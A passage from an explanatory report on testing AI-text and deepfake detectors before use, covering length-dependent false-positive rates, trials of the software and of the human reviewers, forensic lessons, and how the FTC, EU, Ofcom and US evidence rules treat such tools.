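Length needs separate treatment because short texts can have very different error rates. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, analyse detectors whose score is an average over tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. An average over fewer tokens varies more, so more human texts cross a fixed threshold by chance. If the typical human score stays the same at every length, the false-positive rate at length n is:

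false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(z × √(n/n₀))

Here n₀ is the length at which the developer set the threshold, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the number of standard deviations between the average human score and the threshold at that length. For a false positive rate of 1 percent, z is about 2.33. The rate rises to 5 percent at half the original length and to 12 percent at a quarter of it.

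Janga and Zhan tested three open detectors and found that a threshold set on passages of one length can produce more or fewer false positives than intended on passages of another. They set thresholds for a 5 percent false positive rate on 200-token passages, then applied them to 10-token passages. Binoculars flagged 29 percent of the human passages. A detector based on simple word probabilities flagged only 1 percent, because human texts score lower on that measure when they are short, but it also caught very little AI text.

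Their remedy is to calibrate each length separately. For a new passage, they count how many known human passages of similar length scored at least as high:

p = (1 + number of human passages with at least that score) / (1 + number of human passages)

The detector flags the passage only if p is no larger than the chosen false-positive rate. This kept the average false-positive rate very close to 5 percent at every length from 10 to 200 tokens.

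That makes short texts safer to judge, but a flag on one may still be weak evidence. At 10 tokens, the calibrated Binoculars caught only 10.5 percent of AI passages while flagging about 5 percent of human ones, so a flag only doubled the odds that AI wrote the passage. Janga and Zhan therefore add a minimum detection rate. If even an optimistic estimate of the detection rate at a given length falls below the minimum, the detector reports that the text is too short and gives no verdict. With a minimum of 80 percent, none of the three detectors gave a verdict at any length tested. With a minimum of 50 percent, only Binoculars did, and only at 200 tokens. Commercial detectors might do much better, but a college could apply the same rule to them.

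Detectors need to be calibrated by type of text as well as by length. With a single threshold for all the human texts at 50 tokens, the word-probability detector flagged 13.2 percent of Wikipedia passages but 0.8 percent of news passages.

### Run it silently, then test the people

In a silent trial, the college runs the detector on a term's real submissions, but nobody who teaches or grades sees the scores. This can reveal problems that testing on an archive does not, such as trouble with a new file format, a sudden jump in flags after an update, or far more flags than the panel can handle. The trial can't measure the false-positive rate directly, because the college doesn't know which essays students wrote themselves. Including essays typed under supervision would improve the estimate. The college could also interview some flagged students after grades are final and promise not to punish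 them, though some might still lie. It should tell students about the trial.

Next, the college has to test the reviewers. It could ask volunteers to write essays under supervision, attach high AI scores to those essays, and mix them with AI-written ones among the misconduct panel's cases. The volunteers would answer the accusation and appeal if they lost. Panel members would know that some cases were tests, but not which ones. If 60 innocent volunteers took part and the panel cleared them all, the upper limit on its rate of wrongful findings would be about 5 percent. At most about 14 false flags a year would then lead to fewer than one wrongful finding, on average. Real cases might be harder to judge, though, because falsely flagged students may be the ones whose writing most resembles a machine's.

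Forensic scientists call this a black-box test, because it measures only how often people reach the right answer, not how they reach it. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the American president's science advisers, requires such tests for methods that depend on human judgment. In an addendum, PCAST calls them the only way to establish how reliable such a method is.

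Kaminar, writing for an association of Texas prosecutors, objects that the studies behind PCAST's error rates measured individual examiners and did not allow the procedures accredited laboratories use to catch examiners' mistakes, so the error rate in practice should be lower. That may well be true, but finding out requires testing the examiners and the checks together. Likewise, a university that relies on its panel to catch the software's mistakes needs to test the software and the panel together.

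### Publish, monitor and decide when to stop

Students and users can't judge whether the evidence applies to them unless the institution publishes it. They need the detector's version, the source of the test items, the false-positive rate with its upper limit, the results by group, and the outcome of the reviewer test. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* also recommends that institutions state the violation rate they assume, since the share of flags that are correct depends on that rate.

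Buyers could borrow questions for vendors from Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), which illustrates how the British communications regulator might assess software that detects terrorist or child sexual abuse content. A developer would have to report the false-positive rate. To get full marks on overall performance, it would need independent testing before deployment and results broken down by content type and language. Previously accredited software would also need a version history and a log of significant changes.

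For deepfake detectors, anlen and Wojciak, in *TRIED*, set out criteria developed by WITNESS. They draw on cases that its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force analysed between March 2023 and April 2025, and on interviews with fact-checkers and forensic experts. The criteria ask:

- what the tool is for, and whether it works on the material its users actually have
- whom it could harm, and whether users understand its limits
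- how it fits into a wider investigation without passing for a final answer
- whether its training and test data cover different languages, groups and media
- whether people with little money or technical skill can use it
- how the developer finds and fixes failures as generators change
- who is responsible for oversight, updates and eventually retiring the tool

A walkie-talkie recording from Sudan's civil war shows why the second and fourth questions matter. Detectors gave inconclusive results on it because walkie-talkies use different frequencies from those in most training data. Anlen and Wojciak want a tool to warn users when material falls outside its training data, and to explain its results in more detail than a single confidence score, which fact-checkers often find hard to interpret.

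Platforms have a similar guide in *The Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation*. The principles were revised in 2020 and 2021, after many platforms announced more automation during the pandemic and some suspended appeals. Under the first principle, as quoted by EFF, companies should build human rights and due process into every stage of moderation and give users accessible support. They should automate enforcement only with "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy" of the process. Having people review the output of untested software doesn't meet this condition. But the principle does not define "sufficiently high", and the WITNESS questions set no maximum error rate, so a policy could set one.

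The invented college should rerun the detector on its 12,600 test essays every term and after every update. It could suspend the detector after three or more flags and resume only if the detector passes on a fresh sample. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.01 percent would fail about one rerun in eight by chance, but a short suspension does little harm. The college might also stop using the detector after an update without notice, a clearly higher error rate for one group, or a run of successful appeals. It should set these conditions before it starts, because staff who have already penalised students because of the detector will find it harder to admit that it is unreliable.

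### What forensic science and medicine can teach

Courts had the same trouble with untested methods long before AI detectors. In 2002 the FBI used DNA to recheck hairs that its examiners had matched under a microscope, and found that 11 percent of the matches paired hairs from different people. A later review found that examiners had made scientifically invalid statements in more than 95 percent of the cases where prosecutors used hair-comparison testimony against a defendant at trial. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) responded by separating two requirements, and said that experience, professional certification and good intentions cannot replace either. A method has foundational validity if several groups have tested it under suitable conditions and measured its errors. It has validity as applied if the examiner can use it reliably and did so in the case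 at hand.

Both requirements apply to AI detectors. Pangram's results on news and essays help establish that detection can work, but they don't show that a particular college used the tool properly on a particular student. PCAST also recommends quoting the upper limit of an error rate and calculating the rate only from tests that reached a conclusion. In its extreme example, a method gives 990 inconclusive results and ten false matches. Calling that a 1 percent error rate would be misleading, because every definite answer was wrong. The same rule would exclude short texts from the error rate of a detector that gives no verdict on them.

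A valid method can still make errors. Temple Law's *POTUS, PCAST and Forensics* reports that PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as valid but found a substantial false-positive rate, probably higher than many jurors expect. PCAST considers rates of 5 percent or more too high for important judgments in court and suggests that some uses need a much lower rate. Even 1 percent would be far too high for the invented college, because it screens everyone instead of comparing one suspect with a sample. This is closer to searching a large database, where even rare coincidental matches will occur.

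Medical researchers learned that a diagnostic test can look excellent on very sick patients and healthy volunteers, then do much worse on people with ambiguous symptoms. The equivalent ambiguous case for a text detector is an essay that a student wrote and AI polished. Doctors also follow a positive screening result with a different kind of test, and a second detector can serve that purpose if its design differs enough from the first. On 1.77 million pages from before 2022, the open Pangram model and Binoculars, which work differently, both flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent.

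The comparison with medical tests is weaker when people adapt to the test. Viruses sometimes mutate so that a test misses them, but students who cheat can buy software designed to evade detectors. When Jabarian and Imas ran AI passages through one such program, GPTZero missed between 26 and 77 percent of them, depending on the genre and language model. Evasion mostly increases misses, so a detector can keep its low false-positive rate while gradually ceasing to catch anyone except careless or inexperienced students. To avoid making evasion easier, an institution should keep its test essays and exact threshold private, but it can publish its error rates and methods.

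Forensic science also had DNA as an independent way to find old mistakes, but no comparable test can establish years later who wrote an essay. A laboratory kit doesn't normally change overnight either, whereas Pangram released three versions in five days in May 2026. A college that buys such a service should insist on notice of every change or the right to keep using the version it tested.

### Too slow, too costly, soon out of date?

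Software can score an archive quickly, but a silent trial takes a school term. That delay is easy to justify for essays but not for material that could cause serious harm within hours. In such an emergency, a platform could temporarily hide flagged posts, without penalizing users, while people check a random sample of them. Within days it would learn how often the flags were wrong, and it could restore posts hidden by mistake.

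Testing is also cheap compared with licences. At the prices Jabarian and Imas recorded in 2025, scoring a passage of nearly 1,000 words cost about 5 cents with Pangram and 13 cents with GPTZero. Scoring the invented college's 32,600 essays would cost about $1,700 or $4,200. By comparison, the California State University system paid an extra $163,000 for Turnitin's AI detector in 2025. Testing would also take staff time to remove names and run the mock hearings. Small colleges and newsrooms without an archive could share one test if their material was similar.

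The complaint that results soon go out of date applies mainly to detection rates, which new language models can quickly make obsolete. Hao describes detection as a continuing challenge for this reason. A new chatbot does not change how a detector scores essays from 2019, so the false-positive rate on that archive changes only when the vendor updates the detector, and the college can then rerun the test. The archive will slowly become less representative as students' writing changes, so the college should add supervised essays every year. Jabarian and Imas propose routine public audits, like the stress tests that regulators require of banks.

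### Match the evidence to the stakes

A classifier should need more evidence when a false positive can do more harm or the harm is harder to undo, so not every use needs all of these steps.

| Use | Example | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | A fact-checker decides which clip to examine first | Independent tests on similar material, and spot checks of unflagged items |
| Labelling | A platform marks a picture "AI-generated" | A cap, a test on known-innocent items from the platform, and a quick way to correct the label |
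| Removal | A platform takes down a post | All of that, plus results by language and group, a silent trial, and a tested appeal process |
| Punishment | A college fails a student, or a platform closes an account | Every step, plus evidence that does not come from a classifier |

The categories can overlap. In October 2026 a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the story that had just won the Caine Prize for African Writing. The prize's organisers placed the story under review, and the author denies using AI. No official had punished anyone, but a public label can damage a writer's reputation as much as a formal penalty. Triage can also do harm if staff look for problems only in flagged students' work.

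Whether punishment should require separate evidence is debatable. In the college example, more than 99 percent of flags would be correct, which is better than many kinds of evidence that panels accept. Ignoring such a flag would also be unfair to honest students competing with cheats. However, the 99 percent is an average over all writers, and a student whose style regularly misleads the detector cannot use a score to show that this is happening.

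Some tests produce evidence that both sides can examine. Hao describes a tool for exams with a few fixed questions. It compares each answer with a pool of perhaps 200 AI-written answers to the same question and shows the passages that overlap. A panel can read those passages, and a student can argue that they are commonplace. The method doesn't work for open coursework, which has too many possible topics.

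## What do laws and regulators require?

No law yet requires anything like a full sequence of tests before a college fails a student or a platform closes an account. A rule can require evidence before anyone uses a classifier, disclosure while it is in use, or a remedy after it has harmed somebody. As of December 2026, most rules in force require disclosure or a remedy. American courts already expect expert witnesses to show that the AI they rely on is reliable, but the newer rules that would require evidence before use are unfinished, postponed or not yet in operation.

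### What a vendor may claim

The Arizona company Workado advertised its AI Content Detector as 98 percent accurate at telling AI text from human writing. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had put its accuracy on general-purpose text at 53 percent. Workado claimed to have developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned only for academic writing.

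If so, the 53 percent is a result of distribution shift, and a college can learn little from it about how the detector would do on essays. As an overall accuracy figure, it also doesn't show which kind of error was more common. The FTC lists Content at Scale AI as Workado's former name, and the detector called Content at Scale caught no AI text in the 2023 comparison by Weber-Wulff and colleagues. A tool that flags nothing scores 50 percent on an evenly mixed test set. If Workado's detector behaved that way in the later test, its customers paid for a tool that hardly worked, but it led to few accusations against honest writers.

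Workado settled, so no court has ruled on the allegations. The final order, which the FTC approved after a public comment period, bars the company from advertising the accuracy of its detection products unless it has competent and reliable evidence for the claim. Workado must also retract its earlier claims and notify its customers, according to CyberScoop. The standard for that evidence is less clear. In a client alert, *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects it to include information about how a company trained and tested its model.

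The FTC (2025) based its complaint on section 5(a) of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, so other vendors could face the same charge. But the order covers only one seller's claims to its customers. A vendor that doesn't advertise an accuracy figure doesn't need evidence for one, and a college can still punish students based on the results of a detector that nobody has tested on their work.

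### What platforms must report

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to others since February 2024, mainly requires disclosure. Under Article 15, online services above a certain size must publish regular reports on their moderation, including indicators of the accuracy of any automated tools and their "possible rate of error". The largest platforms must report every six months and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language, which is why Google's low figures for Maltese and Irish are public. Article 17 requires a platform to tell users why it removed their content and whether it used automated means.

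The EU's Digital Services Act sets no maximum error rate, so a platform that reports low accuracy has still met its reporting duty under Article 15. Until a common format took effect for the second half of 2025, companies could also choose flattering measures, because the Article required "indicators" of accuracy without specifying which ones. The largest platforms have a separate duty to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. Regulators could perhaps use that duty against a very inaccurate classifier, but they would have to argue each case separately.

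Article 20 lets users complain to the platform about a removal or a ban. The platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Meta's automated rejection of the appeal over the Gaza strike footage would be hard to reconcile with this rule if the user had been in the EU. The original decision to remove or ban can still be fully automated. The rule also doesn't specify how much attention staff must give each complaint, so a platform might argue that one employee supervising thousands of automated rejections is enough. Users who lose can go to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, but its decisions do not bind the platform.

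### Ofcom's accuracy standards

The UK comes closest to requiring validation before use, but only for tools that the state orders companies to use. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can issue a Technology Notice, which requires a platform or search engine to use accredited software to find terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. For child sexual abuse material, the notice can also cover private messages. To be accredited, a tool must meet the standards in *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), which the government published on 4 September.

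The draft that Ofcom released in May is an audit of paperwork under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. Developers answer questions on a number of objectives under each principle. Assessors give 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, and none for missing or misleading evidence. They convert the points for each objective and each principle to a score out of 100 and combine the principles:

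overall score = 0.3 × technical performance + 0.3 × fairness + 0.3 × robustness + 0.1 × maintainability

A tool must score at least 80 on the objective for performance metrics, 40 on every other objective, 60 on each principle and 60 overall. The overall minimum is redundant because the overall score is a weighted average of the four principle scores, each of which must already be at least 60.

The performance objective requires a comprehensive evaluation of the false-positive rate, and the results must show that the tool suits the environments it was designed for. The draft sets no maximum false-positive rate. If Ofcom asked five questions about performance metrics, a developer could get full marks on four, nothing on the fifth, and still pass. For bias, full marks on two of five questions would be enough if the developer did better on the other fairness objectives. So accreditation shows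 that a developer has good evidence about its tool's errors, which is more than most buyers of AI-text detectors have had, but not that the errors are rare enough for a particular use.

The social media company X suggested continuous evaluation, including tests on X itself. Ofcom replied that at the accreditation stage it does not yet know which service will have to use the tool, and that it will consider whether to test compatibility with a particular platform when it is deciding on a notice. The British system therefore allows full validation, on the material the tool will judge, but does not guarantee it. The developer Cyacomb suggested that Ofcom might accredit hash matching in general, but Ofcom insisted on accrediting each product separately because a blanket approval could undermine the standards.

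Ofcom also considered having an assessor run all tools of the same kind on the same dataset, but decided not to make such independent testing compulsory (MLex, *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools*, 2026).

The NSPCC, a British children's charity, opposed compulsory testing. In its *Consultation response form*, it supported reasonably high standards but warned that a separate testing stage would add cost, raise problems of commercial confidentiality and discourage small developers. It warned that Ofcom would then have fewer accredited tools and children would wait longer for protection. The charity also objected to a proposed two-year interval between accreditation rounds, because a useful tool that missed one round would have to wait for the next. Delays harm people, as false positives do, because an image of abuse harms the child in it again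 each time it circulates.

Testing tools has caused little of the delay so far, though the worry is legitimate. The standards appeared almost three years after the Act became law, without any independent testing. When Ofcom reported to Parliament in February 2026, it had issued no notices because the standards did not exist yet (Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices* summarises the report). Even with the standards published, Ofcom needs a working accreditation scheme before it can use the power.

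Platforms can meanwhile use unaccredited software voluntarily, and since March 2025 Ofcom's codes of practice have recommended hash matching for known abuse images in public posts on certain services. Ofcom explains that the codes can't recommend scanning private messages, so a delay in accreditation matters most there. A false flag also intrudes most on an innocent person when the message is private. One compromise would be to accredit matching tools quickly and reserve the slower independent test for classifiers that look for new material, because their errors are much harder to predict.

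Britain may adopt a wider rule. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that certain platforms should assess whether sufficiently accurate, effective and unbiased technology exists to detect a range of illegal content, and use it if it does. Ofcom planned to announce its decision by autumn 2026. Under this proposal, platforms would consider accuracy before deploying a tool, but they would also be under pressure to deploy one.

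### Does the AI Act cover essay detectors?

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI in Annex III, including systems intended for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests". This clearly covers software that watches students through a webcam during an exam. A detector that scores coursework after students have handed it in probably falls outside the wording, because it doesn't monitor students during a test. A college could argue that an assessed essay is a kind of test and that the detector also aims to catch prohibited behaviour. Scoring an essay that students type in an exam hall fits the wording better, though the detector would still judge the finished text and not the student's conduct.

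Whether a detector counts as high-risk depends partly on the vendor, because the Act classifies a system by its provider's intended purpose. A vendor that sells its detector only for coursework can reasonably argue that the high-risk rules do not apply. If a college then used the product to police exams, it might take on the provider's duties. The Act also exempts some listed systems that only perform a preparatory task and pose no significant risk. Vendors who describe a score as the start of a conversation could try to rely on that exemption.

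If a detector counts as high-risk, its provider must test it before selling it, state its accuracy in the instructions, design it so that people can oversee it, and make those people aware of automation bias. A college that uses the detector would have to tell its students. In education, however, the provider checks its own compliance, and the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without specifying a number.

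These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. A product already on the market generally comes under the rules only after a significant change in its design, and nobody has settled whether a routine detector update would count.

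American students have no comparable protection in advance. They can challenge an unfair procedure afterwards, as one did in the Adelphi case, but the ruling did not require the university to test its detector.

### Detector scores and alleged deepfakes in court

Annex III also covers systems that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence, which could include a deepfake detector. Until the rules apply, most efforts to test such detectors are voluntary. In February 2026 the British government announced that it would work with Microsoft and outside experts on a framework for evaluating deepfake detectors against threats such as fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse. The framework seems to have produced no public results yet. Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS have built a benchmark for these tools. Either project could help a newsroom or a police force compare products,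 but neither requires anyone to test a tool before relying on it.

American evidence law already requires some testing. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, an expert who relies on an AI tool has to show that the method is reliable. This requirement does not cover witnesses who are not experts. According to an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. The same would apply to an officer who uploaded a video to a detector and told the court the percentage it gave.

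A committee of judges and lawyers that advises on the federal rules of evidence drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, Judge Furman (2026), explains that the latest version covers AI output that amounts to expert opinion but is offered without an expert. The party offering it would have to prove that the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. Under the draft note, judges would ask questions very close to those a college or platform ought to ask: whether the training data represents the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances,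 and whether independent evaluators have examined it.

Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association argued that courts were already receiving such evidence, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad. The committee revised the rule in May 2026 but did not send it out for new comments, and in June its parent committee returned it for further study, according to Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules.

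A second proposed rule, draft Rule 901(c), deals with claims that evidence is a deepfake. Whoever makes the claim would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated the item. The party offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The committee is holding this draft in reserve because courts have seen few such disputes. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 respondents had dealt with a deepfake issue.

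The first step protects people with genuine recordings from having to answer an unsupported accusation, but the draft leaves open whether a detector's score would be enough to satisfy it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 photographs offered in court are fake, and a detector performs as Reality Defender did in the test by Deshmukh and colleagues. It would flag about 17 of the fakes and 93 of the genuine pictures, so only 15 percent of its flags would be correct. That share could be higher in practice, because disputed pictures are probably fake more often than that and the test used deliberately difficult images. Still, a party could run a photograph through several detectors and show the judge only the one that flagged it. A judge who applied the questions in the Rule 707 note would probably give that score little weight, but Rule 707 may never become law, and judges are generally not bound by the evidence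 rules when deciding whether to admit evidence.

Courts have some remedies against baseless claims that evidence is fake. Furman cites a New York case in which a federal judge overturned a verdict for the defendant because defence counsel had told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Family covered | Stage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
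| FTC order against Workado, final | AI-text detectors | Evidence before advertising, with a remedy for past claims | Binds one seller and no users |
| EU Digital Services Act, in force | Moderation classifiers | Disclosure during use, remedy afterwards | No maximum error rate |
| UK accuracy standards, published but needing an accreditation scheme | Moderation classifiers and matching tools | Evidence before compulsory use | No numerical limit in the May draft, and no compulsory independent test |
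| EU AI Act, high-risk rules from 2 December 2027 | Exam monitoring, and possibly some text and deepfake detectors | Evidence before use, disclosure during use | Probably leaves out coursework, and education vendors assess themselves |
| British framework and Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS benchmark, voluntary | Deepfake detectors | Evidence before use | Nobody has to use them |
| US draft Rule 707, not in force | Any AI output offered without an expert | Evidence before use in court | May never take effect |
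| US draft Rule 901(c), held in reserve | Alleged deepfakes | Evidence before a court admits a disputed item | Silent on whether a detector score justifies an inquiry |
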